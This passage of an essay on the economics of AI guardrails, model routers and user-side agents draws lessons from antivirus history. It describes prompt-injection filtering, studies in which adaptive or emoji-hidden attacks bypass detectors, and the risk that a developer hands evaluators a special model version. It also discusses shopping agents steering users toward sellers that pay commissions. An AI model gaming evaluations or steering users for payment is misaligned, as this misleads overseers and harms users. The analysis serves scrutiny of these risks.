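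Both arguments had some force, and the result was a compromise. Microsoft kept the block but, under pressure from the European Commission, provided official interfaces through which Windows notifies security products of events such as a program starting. In 2009, Microsoft promised the Commission that outside security products could use the same interfaces as its own.

The Russian company Kaspersky later complained to competition authorities in Russia and Europe that Windows 10 had removed or disabled outside antivirus programs during upgrades, and that Microsoft gave vendors too little time to adapt to new versions. It also objected to limits on the messages vendors could show when a subscription ran out, which is when users decide whether to renew or accept Microsoft's product. In August 2017 Microsoft agreed to give vendors more time and let them show their own renewal notices, and Kaspersky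 withdrew its complaints. In 2024 the US government banned sales of Kaspersky's software, fearing that Russia could exploit the software's deep access to customers' computers.

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that ran partly in the kernel. The update crashed more than eight million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that a judge had dismissed a suit by shareholders who said CrowdStrike had hidden inadequate testing.

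The outage gave Microsoft a much better argument for moving other companies' security software out of the kernel than it had in 2006. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced that selected vendors would receive an early version of a platform on which antivirus runs as an ordinary program. If the antivirus fails, the computer should keep working. But an attacker who reaches the kernel can hide more easily from a program outside it, and the vendor sees only what Microsoft's interfaces show.

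Tony Anscombe of the antivirus company ESET told Geller, a reporter at Cybersecurity Dive, that moving security software out of the kernel was "a huge, huge task". Vendors had to go through decades of code and list every feature that depended on the kernel. Petri's *Ignite 2025* (2025) reports that Microsoft announced further steps in November 2025, including stricter certification of drivers, the programs that run in the kernel. Microsoft has begun to move security vendors out of the kernel, but heise's *Microsoft wants to make Windows drivers more secure* notes that it would continue to support outside companies' kernel drivers.

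The vendors have been far more cooperative than in 2006. Bitdefender said it was "pleased to collaborate". That may be sincere, but the comment appeared in Microsoft's own announcement, and Bitdefender needs the new interfaces to work. Vendors that join Microsoft's partner programme must test their response to incidents and follow its rules for releasing updates safely. These requirements are sensible after the outage, but Microsoft wrote them and is a competitor. "Yes, we compete with the vendors," Microsoft's David Weston acknowledged in CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors*. The fairest test of the new platform will be whether Microsoft's own antivirus has to use the same interfaces.

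### Who pays the testers

Most buyers can't judge antivirus software, so they rely on laboratories such as AV-TEST in Germany and AV-Comparatives in Austria. The laboratories expose each product to malicious files and websites, count how many it stops, and check how often it raises a false alarm. Much of their income comes from the vendors, who pay for testing and for the right to advertise the results, much as bond issuers pay the agencies that rate them.

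The testers have nevertheless been harsh at times. AV-TEST refused to certify Microsoft's free antivirus in late 2012, though it gave the built-in version full marks in 2019. In 2015, AV-TEST, AV-Comparatives and Virus Bulletin found that the Chinese company Qihoo 360 had submitted for testing a version that used Bitdefender's detection engine, while ordinary users received one that used Qihoo's own. The three testers withdrew all of Qihoo's awards for that year.

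Testing laboratories could catch Qihoo supplying a special version because anyone could download the version that customers used and compare it with the one in the test. A laboratory that passes a poor product also risks being contradicted by another laboratory within months. An AI evaluator that tests a released model should make the same comparison, in case the developer has supplied a special version.

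NSS Labs, an American company, relied more on selling its reports to businesses choosing security products. In 2017 it planned to publish a poor rating for CrowdStrike's Falcon. CrowdStrike said the testing was faulty and incomplete, and asked a court to stop publication. The judge refused and NSS published the rating, according to TechTarget. NSS had continued to test Falcon publicly with software it bought through a reseller, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'*. When the companies settled in 2019, NSS admitted the test was inaccurate, retracted the results and apologised.

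NSS had meanwhile sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO). AMTSO's members include more vendors than testers, according to Schwabe's *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO*. AMTSO had adopted a voluntary standard for running tests, and NSS alleged that the vendors were using it to boycott testers that didn't comply.

A standard can protect vendors from careless testing, and NSS's retraction suggests they needed some protection. But a standard can also give vendors a respectable reason to avoid a tester they dislike. The Department of Justice told the court that reading the legal exemption for standards bodies too broadly could protect conduct that competition law forbids. In August 2019 the judge dismissed the claims, partly because NSS had not shown how the alleged boycott damaged the market, TechTarget reported. The judge allowed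 NSS to amend its complaint, but NSS dropped the case that December. NSS Labs (2019) maintained that it had found evidence of vendors conspiring to avoid independent tests.

NSS closed in October 2020, blaming the pandemic, while the laboratories that vendors pay are still operating. One closure in an unusual year is weak evidence that buyers won't fund a tester, but NSS had the same free-riding problem as the early rating agencies, and it also had to pay for lawsuits against much larger companies.

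AMTSO's membership suggests a risk for AI. If developers outnumbered evaluators in the body that sets testing standards, they could influence every evaluation without hiring any evaluators.

### Protection for nearly everyone, from one supplier

Because the free antivirus in Windows runs by default, it reaches owners whom the paid market never did, including those who, as in Varian's example, would hardly pay to keep their machines from attacking others. In 2013 Microsoft reported that about a quarter of the Windows computers it had examined had no up-to-date antivirus, and that infections were 5.5 times as common on those computers as on protected ones. Their owners may have been careless in other ways too, so antivirus may not explain the whole gap.

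The built-in antivirus also improved, if AV-TEST's results are a fair guide. In April 2026 Microsoft said that most Windows 11 users do not need another antivirus (Windows Latest, *Microsoft quietly reveals whether you need a third-party antivirus software*, 2026). Microsoft has an interest in saying so, but it conceded that power users and companies might still want one (TechRepublic, *Microsoft*, 2026).

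One concern is that Microsoft, whose mistakes let attackers into Windows, now also supplies most households' defence against them. Microsoft has a reason to play down a flaw in Windows, whereas an independent vendor gains customers by publicising it. An attacker who learns to evade Microsoft's antivirus can reach a huge number of homes at once. Microsoft also decides which interfaces its remaining competitors may use.

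For an ordinary household, the benefits so far seem to outweigh these drawbacks. But Microsoft's antivirus improved while outside laboratories were publishing its failures and rivals were selling better products, and nobody knows whether it would have improved without them. Those rivals now depend largely on business customers and on services other than antivirus.

An AI developer that included a good safety filter or agent guardrail with its model could protect people just as widely, and would put the same pressure on companies that sell such products separately. Outsiders might find it harder to keep checking this protection than the antivirus software in Windows, because the model usually runs on the developer's own computers.

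## Safety filters and agent guardrails sold to businesses

Businesses are now the main buyers of safety filters and agent guardrails, which vendors often combine in one product. Businesses also kept buying security software after Microsoft built free antivirus into Windows.

### What the buyer gets

Suppose an insurance company uses an AI agent to handle claims. A customer uploads a garage's invoice and asks when he will be paid. A typical product does four things with this request:

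1. It checks the prompt for attempts to override the agent's instructions, for subjects the insurer has banned and for personal data the model does not need.
2. It checks each tool call. When the agent opens the invoice or searches the claims database, the software inspects both the request and what comes back, since the invoice may contain hidden instructions.
3. It checks the reply for other customers' details or abusive language before anyone sees it.
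4. It logs each decision, so an auditor can later find out what the agent tried to do and which rule stopped it.

In October 2026, Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, updated its Prisma AIRS product to check tool calls. According to Agent Security Index's *Prisma AIRS*, the check blocks hidden instructions in a tool's inputs and removes sensitive data from its outputs. Each agent can also have its own identity and permissions, so the log shows which agent acted.

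Amazon sells two versions of the text check. One blocks text that violates the buyer's policy. The other, according to the cloud consultancy Classmethod, returns a score between 0 and 1 for dangers such as violence or an attempted attack, and the buyer sets the cutoff.

### A bill for ten million calls

Amazon publishes its prices, so a buyer can work out the bill in advance. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) listed the content filter at $0.15 per 1,000 "text units", with another $0.15 for blocking banned topics. Tech Jack Solutions' *What Is Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* still listed $0.15 for the content filter in May 2026. According to the software company Wring, a text unit is 1,000 characters, and Guardrails checks both the prompt and the reply.

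Suppose a firm makes ten million calls a month, each with a 2,000-character prompt and a 2,000-character reply. On each call the agent also reads a 10,000-character document, which the firm checks for hidden instructions.

| Check | Text units per month | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Content filter on prompts and replies | 40 million | $6,000 |
| Banned topics in prompts and replies | 40 million | $6,000 |
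| Content filter on documents | 100 million | $15,000 |
| Total | 180 million | $27,000 |

If the model costs two cents a call, or $200,000 a month, the checks add 13.5 percent. Documents account for more than half of the checking cost, so agents that read a lot cost more to protect. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* lists about €0.26 per 1,000 units on Amazon's separate European cloud, where the same month of checks would cost about €46,600.

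Before Amazon cut its prices in December 2024, the bill would have been $145,000. Amazon can afford to charge little for a filter that encourages customers to run their models on its computers. A start-up that sells only a filter has to compete with that price.

Each check also takes time, because the software usually runs its own small model. If a check takes a tenth of a second and an agent makes 20 tool calls, checking each call and its result adds four seconds.

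False alarms can cost more than the software. Suppose a firm checks 10 million calls a month and one in 10,000 is an attack. A filter that catches 90 percent of attacks but wrongly flags 0.5 percent of harmless calls would stop 900 attacks and raise about 50,000 false alarms, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms would be real. If each false alarm costs the firm a dollar in lost sales and annoyed customers, together they cost about $50,000 a month, almost twice the bill for the checks. The firm will be tempted to make the filter less sensitive.

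### Whose losses the buyer counts

Businesses buy these products largely to avoid their own losses. In 2023, Samsung employees pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT, and the company restricted staff use of such tools. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot misled a passenger about a discount. The products' logs also help a company show regulators, and sometimes insurers, that it supervises its agents. The investment research firm Sacra expects the EU's AI Act and voluntary standards to increase demand.

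Another reason is that many companies use models from several developers. A bank that runs Claude, Gemini and GPT would rather write one policy on customer data and apply it to all three than maintain three sets of rules in three formats.

Few of these reasons lead a buyer to protect strangers. Suppose a company sells a writing assistant and blocks any request with a danger score above 0.8. Lowering the limit to 0.6 would stop 100 more scam letters a month, each costing its victim $500. It would also block 20,000 more harmless requests, each costing the company a dollar. The victims would save $50,000 and the company would lose $20,000, so the change is worth making. But the victims are not customers, so the company will probably leave the limit at 0.8 unless the law or bad publicity makes the scams expensive for it. A criminal who downloads a model and runs it on his own computer will not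 install a guardrail.

### How well the products work

The independent evidence on filters is discouraging, at least against a determined attacker. In 2025 Hackett and colleagues, from Lancaster University and the AI security company Mindgard, tested six detection systems, including ones from Microsoft and Meta. Some of the attacks were simple, such as hiding text inside emoji, and in some cases they got past a detector every time. Mindgard sells security testing, so it benefits when people worry about filters.

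*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reports similar results. The team attacked 12 published defences, adjusting each attack in response to what the defence blocked. Most of the defences failed more than 90 percent of the time, although their creators had typically reported failure rates near zero. The defences included a detector from Protect AI and Google's Model Armor, both already available to businesses. Most attackers are less skilled and persistent than these researchers, so a filter can fail this test and still stop many of the attacks a business receives.

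Ordinary tests show large differences between products. In 2025 researchers at Palo Alto, which sells a competing product, compared the built-in filters of three cloud companies. Two of the filters blocked about nine in ten malicious prompts, and the third blocked about half. One of the two stricter filters also blocked roughly one in eight harmless prompts, while the other blocked fewer than one in a hundred. The researchers did not name the companies, so buyers cannot tell which filter performed best.

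A buyer can compare filters itself, though it needs more test attacks than it might expect. If one filter misses 5 percent of attacks and another misses 10 percent, a test with 100 attacks could easily rank them in the wrong order. With 500 attacks, the better filter would almost certainly score higher. But a fixed set of attacks only measures how a filter handles known tricks, and is a poor guide to how it would handle an attacker who keeps trying new ones.

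Test results also go out of date. AWS automatically updates the models behind its guardrails and recommends that customers keep testing. The updates probably improve the filter overall, but a customer that tested it in March may be running a different version by June.

Antivirus buyers could compare scores from several established laboratories, but much of the published evidence on guardrails comes from researchers who tested a few products once, or from companies that sell similar products. A company without its own security researchers will find it hard to tell a good guardrail from a bad one, so it may well choose a brand it already knows.

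### Free filters and who funds them

Several developers give filters away. OpenAI offers a free moderation service to companies that build on its models, and anyone can download its gpt-oss-safeguard filter. Meta publishes Llama Guard, which classifies text, and LlamaFirewall, which also monitors agents. The chip company Nvidia maintains Garak, a free program that searches models for weaknesses. Developers benefit when businesses feel safe enough to use more AI, which also increases demand for Nvidia's chips.

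A free filter still needs computers to run on and someone to write the policy, investigate false alarms and install updates. If an engineer who costs $200,000 a year spends half her time on this, the firm pays more than $8,000 a month before computing costs, compared with the $6,000 Amazon would charge for the basic content filter. Free software therefore suits companies that have engineers to spare or data they cannot send to anyone else.

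ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a nonprofit that launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 to build free safety software, mainly for online platforms that cannot afford their own. Its tools include Osprey, which began at the chat company Discord and helps staff investigate abuse, and Coop, a system for reviewing reported content. ROOST also worked with OpenAI on the release of gpt-oss-safeguard.

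ROOST's early backers included Discord, Google, OpenAI, Roblox and philanthropies such as the Knight Foundation. They gave more than $27 million to cover its first four years, or about $7 million a year. Google and OpenAI develop leading models, so ROOST could lose support that would be hard to replace if it antagonised them. Its software is less vulnerable than its budget because anyone may keep using and changing the code if the organisation closes.

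ROOST mostly helps people moderate what users post, so it does not replace a guardrail that checks an agent's payments. It does reach small platforms that no guardrail vendor would find worth pursuing, but its funding depends on a few companies and foundations wanting to help those platforms.

### Who bought the start-ups

Large security companies have bought most of the best-known guardrail start-ups. The first eight prices below come from *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, a market review by the analyst firm Forrester. The prices for Seraphic and Koi come from Curry (2026), *Cybersecurity M&A Targets AI Agents and Browser Security*, and the last price comes from Deutscher (2026), *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*.

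| Year | Buyer | Company bought | Price | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Cisco | Robust Intelligence | $500 million | Estimate |
| 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million | Given without qualification |
| 2025 | Tenable | Apex Security | $105 million | Approximate |
| 2025 | SentinelOne | Prompt Security | $250 million | Approximate |
| 2025 | Cato Networks | Aim Security | $300–350 million | Estimated range |
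| 2025 | CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260 million | Given without qualification |
| 2025 | Check Point | Lakera | $300 million | Estimate; the companies gave no price |
| 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million | Given without qualification |
| 2026 | CrowdStrike | Seraphic | $400 million | Approximate |
| 2026 | Palo Alto Networks | Koi | $400 million | Given without qualification |
| 2026 | CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI and Dreadnode | $495 million together | Reported |

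Seraphic protects web browsers and Koi examines the software on employees' computers, so their products are closely related to guardrails. Lakera, a more typical case, sold one product for testing an AI system before release and another for protecting it in use, according to SecurityWeek's *Check Point to Acquire AI Security Firm Lakera*.

Forrester thinks the acquirers wanted skilled staff and a quick start, and above all did not want to be the only big vendor with nothing to offer on AI. The start-ups' customers had tight security budgets, and countries had different rules about where data and staff must be located. The purchases were also small. Curry reports that Palo Alto spent $29 billion in 2025 on Protect AI and two other companies. Protect AI accounted for about 2 percent of that.

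These buyers don't depend on selling a leading AI model, so their guardrails still pass the ownership test. The danger is closer to what happened with antivirus. A customer that already has Cisco's security products can add Cisco's AI guardrails without choosing a new supplier, and Sacra considers this convenience a bigger threat to small rivals than the quality of Cisco's product. Once the guardrail is one item in a large contract, the customer may never compare it with alternatives. Forrester advises customers to ask whether their vendor will bundle AI security or sell it separately.

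Investors still expect some start-ups to succeed or find buyers. On 3 September 2026, HiddenLayer announced $100 million in new funding to protect AI systems in use, including coding agents (Arghire 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). AIR Security launched publicly the same day with $50 million and a firewall for agents (Townsend 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*). Money from investors pays salaries for a few years, but it does not show that revenue from customers will keep an independent vendor in business.

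### Promptfoo under OpenAI

Buyers use Promptfoo to test whether their models and guardrails work. It generates attacks, sends them to an AI system and grades the responses. It can also turn the weaknesses it finds into rules that block similar attacks. The basic software is free, but large companies pay for shared dashboards, support and more than 10,000 test requests a month. More than 350,000 developers had used the tool by March 2026, when OpenAI announced that it was buying the company, according to Webster and D'Angelo's *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*.

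The price is undisclosed. Investors had valued Promptfoo at about $85.5 million the previous July.

OpenAI said it would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for running business agents, and keep developing the free project. The founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised the tool would remain open source and support "a diverse range of providers and models". The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reported that OpenAI had pledged to keep the current licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the code.

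So far the public record is consistent with these promises. According to its project page in April, Promptfoo could still compare OpenAI's models with those of Anthropic and others. A copy from August or earlier had the same licence and contained 8,699 recorded changes, 512 more than in April. The count doesn't show how important the changes were, but OpenAI had evidently not abandoned the project.

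On 3 June OpenAI also announced the end of Evals, its own competing service for testing AI applications, and recommended Promptfoo as the replacement. OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled the final shutdown for 30 November. Customers who moved now keep their tests in their own file, which they can run on their own computers against any developer's model, so they depend less on OpenAI. OpenAI would also annoy its customers by neglecting the free tool it recommended to them.

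The remaining worry is bias that would be hard to notice. The start-up TinyFish wrote that Promptfoo's neutrality "was the product". It pointed out that OpenAI had announced no separation between the team behind the free project and the team selling Frontier, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 grades the attack tests by default. Users can choose a different grader, but many people keep default settings, so an OpenAI model may often grade its competitors.

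If the team found one attack that works on GPT and another that works on Claude, publishing both quickly would help everyone who uses the tool. If it published the Claude attack at once and the GPT attack a month later, after OpenAI had fixed the problem, GPT would look safer and outsiders would see nothing unusual. There is no evidence that this has happened. To rule it out, outsiders would need to know when the team found each attack as well as when it published it.

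Promptfoo's open licence limits how badly OpenAI could treat its users, because those who lose confidence can copy the code and start a rival project. Leaving would still be difficult. TinyFish doubts that a rival could easily attract the same 248 contributors and large companies. The new project would also have to pay for the computing that creates new attacks.

Sacra expected companies worried about bias to move to neutral competitors such as Protect AI, SPLX and Noma Security. Palo Alto already owned Protect AI, and the security company Zscaler had bought SPLX in 2025. Both remain neutral between model developers, which is probably what these customers care about most.

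### Do several models keep a guardrail independent?

Vendors often argue that independent guardrails will survive because customers use several developers' models. The argument is at least partly sound, since OpenAI has little reason to build an excellent filter for Claude, and a company that relied on each developer's own filter would have to learn and test a new one whenever it switched developers.

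A product that covers many models doesn't have to come from an independent start-up. Amazon develops its own models, and its guardrails work with OpenAI's and Google's models as well as those on Amazon's cloud. Promptfoo, which OpenAI owns, tests many developers' models. Cisco and Palo Alto sell protection across models as part of much larger contracts. Customers that use several models have a reason to want one guardrail for all of them, and any of these companies can supply it.

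A vendor also needs access to each model's traffic. This is easy when the customer writes its own application and can send every prompt through the guardrail first, but harder when employees use a finished product. According to Agent Security Index, Palo Alto inspects prompts in the business version of Claude through Claude's own connection points. If Anthropic closed or restricted them, Palo Alto would no longer be able to inspect that traffic, even if many customers wanted it to.

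The eight companies on Forrester's list all sold to businesses that could choose among many models, and all eight were acquired within about 18 months. This does not necessarily mean they failed, since an owner may prefer $300 million today to years of competing with Amazon. The acquisitions suggest that businesses will still be able to buy protection that works across several models, mostly from large security and cloud companies.

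### What routers earn for convenience

A model router also sits between a business and many developers, but customers buy it mainly for convenience. One router, OpenRouter, gives them a single connection to more than 500 models. If one supplier fails or raises its price, the router can send the request to another. OpenRouter adds a 5.5 percent fee to what most paying customers spend on models, according to Marks's *OpenRouter*, a profile by the investment firm Contrary.

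The firm with ten million calls would pay OpenRouter $11,000 a month on its $200,000 of model use, close to the $12,000 that Amazon would charge to filter its prompts and replies. Yet investors value OpenRouter far more highly than guardrail companies. In August 2026 the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter. Neither company gave a price, but The Next Web's *Stripe seals its OpenRouter deal for a reported $7.5bn or more* cited press reports of $7.5 billion and more than $8 billion. The lower figure is about three times what buyers paid for all eight guardrail companies on Forrester's list.

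It is also 150 times OpenRouter's annualized revenue in April, which Marks puts at $50 million, so Stripe is paying mostly for growth it expects. Annualized revenue had been $10 million the previous October. Stripe may also care more about controlling how businesses pay for AI than about the fee.

Still, customers can see the benefits of routing more easily than those of guardrails. Their next bill is lower when a router switches to a cheaper supplier, and they notice when requests keep working during an outage. When a guardrail works, they see either nothing or a blocked request that may have been harmless.

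The fee also gives a router a financial reason to avoid cheaper models, since moving a request from a model that costs two cents to one that costs one cent halves its fee on that request. Marks argues that good routing attracts enough extra use to keep OpenRouter's interests in line with its customers'. That may be true while OpenRouter has close competitors, and Axios' *What's behind Stripe's OpenRouter move* (2026) reports that the expense-management company Ramp is building a router. Large customers can also leave and connect to the developers directly. One that spends $10 million a year on models would save $550,000, enough to pay two or three engineers.

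As of April 2026, OpenRouter let customers restrict which models and suppliers received their requests, but gave them few ways to check the text itself. Its competitor Portkey could search prompts and replies for personal data, record each call in detail and control which tools an agent used. Palo Alto bought Portkey in 2026 and planned to make it the gateway between Prisma AIRS customers and their models.

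Combining routers with guardrails could spread protection to customers who would never have bought a guardrail by itself, much as Windows did by including antivirus software. The router's owner would then choose most customers' default filter, and because it charges for traffic, it would be tempted to choose one that rarely interrupts that traffic.

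## Services that act for the user

Guardrails and routers serve the businesses that buy them. A person who wants software that acts for her usually has to get it elsewhere, and several services that tried to provide it have closed. Researchers developed the idea for social media years before AI agents could shop or book travel.

### The middleware proposal

In November 2020, a group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama set out the idea in the Stanford Program on Democracy and the Internet's *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale*. Facebook, Google and Twitter would let outside companies decide how to filter and rank what each user sees, and users would choose among those companies. One user might choose a service that labels doubtful news, and another might choose one that puts locally made goods first in product searches.

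Fukuyama described a range of versions to ProMarket (2020). In the most ambitious, the platform only stores and delivers posts, and the outside company ranks them and designs the screen. In the mildest, the platform keeps its own feed and the outside company adds labels such as "this is disputed". By 2021 his group preferred a lighter version, according to Reisman's *Scholars Reckon with Democracy and Social Media* (2021). Platforms would keep removing pornography, graphic violence and incitement to crime, work that is expensive but causes less political argument. Outside companies would handle political posts.

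Fukuyama objected to the power of whoever runs a platform, even someone who uses it well. If a platform with 100 million users quietly showed fewer posts that support one candidate, the change would reach all of them. If ten outside companies each ranked posts for 10 million people, one biased company would reach only a tenth as many. Its users could also switch companies without losing touch with their friends on the platform. Leaving the platform is much harder because it could mean losing touch with them. Fukuyama doubted that breaking up Facebook would work because people would soon gather on one of the successors to be with their friends.

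In 2020 he warned that a new owner might buy Twitter and start labelling posts in the opposite direction, and Elon Musk bought it in 2022.

Critics replied that some users would choose a service that fed them conspiracy theories. Fukuyama agreed, but he thought a country with free speech should only stop platforms from spreading false opinions to tens of millions of people, not try to eliminate those opinions. People who worry mainly about falsehood rather than concentrated power have less reason to want middleware.

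### Keller's four problems

Daphne Keller, a Stanford legal scholar and former Google lawyer, likes the proposal but named four unsolved problems in *The Future of Platform Power* (2021). Small companies may be unable to process the amount of data involved, it is unclear who would pay them, judging posts is expensive, and a user's feed contains other people's private posts.

The data problem has partial solutions. People post perhaps 500 million items a day on X (formerly Twitter), and a start-up could not afford to rank them all whenever a user opens the app. But a service that only labels or hides posts needs to check just the ones its users are about to see, as Hogg, DiResta and colleagues (2024) explain in *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware*. With 10,000 users who each see 300 posts a day, it would check at most 3 million, less than 1 percent of the total. Services that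 rank everything can share one index of posts, as they do on the social network Bluesky.

The cost of judging posts is harder to reduce. Facebook uses tens of thousands of moderators, working in dozens of languages. Keller suggests a shared database of basic information, so that only one company has to pay to translate a viral Brazilian song, for example, and each service can then decide for itself how to handle it. But facts and judgements are difficult to separate, and if every service relied on Facebook's description of a post, they might all judge it the way Facebook did.

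An earlier project, the Internet Content Rating Association, hoped in the early 2000s that outside groups, such as churches and health charities, would each publish their own lists of websites to block or allow. The groups never came forward, because the work was tedious and the project gave them no way to earn money from it. Keller, Husovec and Knodel (2025) still named costly work as an obstacle in *Bluesky Community Guidelines Input*.

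The privacy problem arises because one person's consent does not cover her friends. Suppose a woman lets a middleware company read her Facebook feed, where her cousin has posted a false claim about vaccines for friends only. Fukuyama would not let the company see the post, which protects the cousin but prevents the company from labeling the claim. The company would miss many posts this way, since Bailey and colleagues, whom Keller cites, found that only about 54 of the average Facebook user's 328 friends had public statuses.

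Hogg and colleagues suggest running the outside company's software on the platform's servers, so that the software can sort private posts without the company receiving them. This would solve much of the privacy problem, but Facebook would have to build and run a service for its competitors, which it is unlikely to do without payment or a legal duty.

### Five ways to pay for it

Fukuyama told ProMarket that people would probably pay something for middleware, but not enough to support many companies.

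Tracy Chou, a software engineer who had faced harassment on Twitter, launched Block Party in 2021 to help people escape abuse there. The company introduced paid subscriptions that October and raised $4.8 million from investors in 2022, according to People of Color in Tech (2024). Twitter had agreed to supply the data for free, but that agreement expired after Musk's takeover, and Twitter asked for $42,000 a month, TIME reported. At $8 a month each, Block Party would have needed 5,250 subscribers just to cover that fee. It closed the service in 2023 and returned in 2024 with Privacy Party, which manages people's privacy settings on several networks.

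Blacksky, which began as a feed for Black users of Bluesky, now has its own app and moderation. It serves more than 3 million members, according to *Blacksky Isn't Just Another Bluesky. Here's the Difference* (Rando, 2026). Blacksky says on its fundraising page that it relies entirely on user subscriptions, which start at $7 a month. In the second half of 2026 it was raising $6,158 a month towards a goal of $7,500. That means it had at most 880 subscribers, or about one for every 3,400 members. Its income was about $74,000 a year, roughly enough for one employee.

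Fukuyama preferred to fund middleware from a share of the platform's advertising income, which he thought would require a law. Facebook's revenue in 2023 was more than $200 per user in the United States and Canada. If middleware received 3 percent of that, a service with 100,000 users there would get at least $600,000 a year without charging them.

If a service's payment rises with the number of ads a user sees, the service earns more by keeping her scrolling. Nathalie Maréchal, then at the research group Ranking Digital Rights, raised this objection in 2021. A fixed amount per user would avoid the problem, though services would then have a reason to sign up people who barely use them. Hogg and colleagues note that a platform could also share revenue voluntarily, but it could later stop.

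Institutions often want filters and have money to pay for them. In the discussion *Reconciling Social Media & Democracy* (Hendrix 2021), Fukuyama imagined universities jointly funding a nonprofit to rate the credibility of websites, and requiring students to use its ratings on campus networks. American schools already buy web filters, partly because a 2000 law makes filtering a condition of some federal internet subsidies.

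When an institution such as a school chooses the filter, its users can't switch to another, so they lose the choice that was meant to limit anyone's power over them. An employer, for example, could buy a filter that hides posts by union organisers. Institutional buyers can also give in to political pressure, as advertising agencies did over NewsGuard, the only existing example of middleware in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021).

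Donors have supported some labelers on Bluesky, which are services that attach labels to posts. Anyone can run a labeler, and users decide which ones to follow and what to hide. Bluesky's *Labeling Services Microgrants* (2024) offered $500 to each approved labeler from a $10,000 fund, enough for 20 labelers, and Amazon added $5,000 in cloud credits. At $20 an hour, $500 pays a moderator for 25 hours.

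One of the first grants went to Aegis, a volunteer-run labeler mainly for LGBTQ and marginalised users. It closed the next month, after users criticised its moderators' conduct and labels. A second labeler, Taurus, took on some of the work but soon closed too, because it had too much to do and too little support. *Last Month in Bluesky* (2024) reported that the two had been the largest labelers for content moderation. In March 2025 the nonprofit IFTAS (2025) discontinued its own Bluesky labeler along with most of its other services. Fediverse Report attributed the closures to a lack of funding.

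More money might have saved IFTAS and perhaps Taurus, but it is less clear that it would have saved Aegis, which had lost its users' trust. Bluesky has stopped taking grant applications, but in October 2026 it announced plans for payment tools that would work across every app on its network, according to EconoTimes' *Bluesky Plans Network-Wide Payment Tools as It Seeks Revenue Beyond Ads*. These could help labelers collect money from people who already want to give it. Van der Meer's *Before the Shape Sets* (2026) is about whether the network can support lasting businesses besides Bluesky.

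A service that earns commissions can be free to users without relying on donors. Honey, a browser extension that PayPal bought for $4 billion in 2020, looks for discount codes when someone pays at an online shop, and the shop pays Honey a commission. In December 2024 a YouTube investigator accused Honey of taking commissions that belonged to the people who had recommended the product, and of withholding better codes at the request of shops that paid it. PayPal replied that Honey followed the industry's normal rules. Even if Honey did nothing wrong, a shop that pays it commissions has a reason to ask it to withhold better codes.

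### Agents for platforms and agents for people

An AI shopping agent can favour whoever pays it in more ways than Honey can, because it can choose the product and the seller as well as the discount.

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes agents by whose interests they serve. A platform agent belongs to a company that runs or hopes to run a platform, and acts in that company's interests. An agent advocate acts only for its user, ideally on her own device or in an encrypted private cloud. The difference is like that between a matchmaker, who deals with both sides and may profit from either, and a lawyer, who represents one.

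Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to prevail by default. Companies such as Google and Amazon already have the users, the data and billions of dollars of AI investment to recover. An agent that has spent years learning a user's tastes is also hard to replace, so the user may put up with some steering rather than start again with a new one.

An advocate could compare offers across websites, block tracking, or combine feeds from several social networks. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to fund computing power and AI models that no platform owns. They also propose credentials that identify who is responsible for an agent, clearinghouses that watch for fraud and collusion between agents, and rules that stop platforms from shutting advocates out.

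They concede that engineers can't yet guarantee an agent's loyalty and that many people may prefer the convenience of a platform's agent. A company that starts out selling advocates could also change sides, since it wants profits too.

Kapoor and colleagues call advocates a "pareto improvement", meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. This seems too strong, because an agent that reads a news site for its user and skips the ads takes away income that pays for the news. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that advocates could make small payments to publishers, deciding case by case whether an article is worth the price. That might work, but the user would then pay for articles she used to get for free.

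Existing services act for users to varying degrees, and the table gives the latest prices with their dates.

| Service | What it does for the user | What the user pays | Who else pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacksky | Filters and moderates a social feed | Optional, from $7 a month (2026) | Nobody, by its own account |
| Duck.ai | Passes questions to AI models without the user's IP address | Nothing, or $9.99 a month for a plan with stronger models (2025) | DuckDuckGo, which earns money from search ads |
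| Permission Slip | Tells companies to delete or stop selling personal data | Nothing (2023) | Consumer Reports, the nonprofit that runs it |
| Rocket Money | Negotiates phone and internet bills | 35 to 60 percent of the first year's savings (2025) | Nobody, for this service |
| Purchases inside ChatGPT | Finds and buys products | No extra charge (2025) | The seller, through a fee on each sale |

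Rocket Money earns nothing from a negotiation unless the bill falls, so the company and its customer both want a lower price. But it may not share her interest in a good connection, because it would also be paid for moving her to a cheaper, slower plan.

When OpenAI launched purchases in ChatGPT, it said the seller's fee would not affect how products ranked. It has also said that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. But according to Groundwork Collaborative's *NEW OP-ED*, research from the University of Washington and Princeton found that AI agents were more likely to suggest expensive products and payday loans once ads had been added. Groundwork campaigns against such practices, so it has a reason to present the findings starkly.

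### What a 5 percent commission is worth

Suppose a woman spends $6,000 a year through an agent. Seller A pays the agent a 5 percent commission and seller B pays nothing. Each has the better offer for half of what she buys. An honest agent sends $3,000 to each seller and earns $150. An agent that always steers her to A earns $300, which is $150 more. If A's goods are 10 percent worse value on the purchases that should have gone to B, she loses $300.

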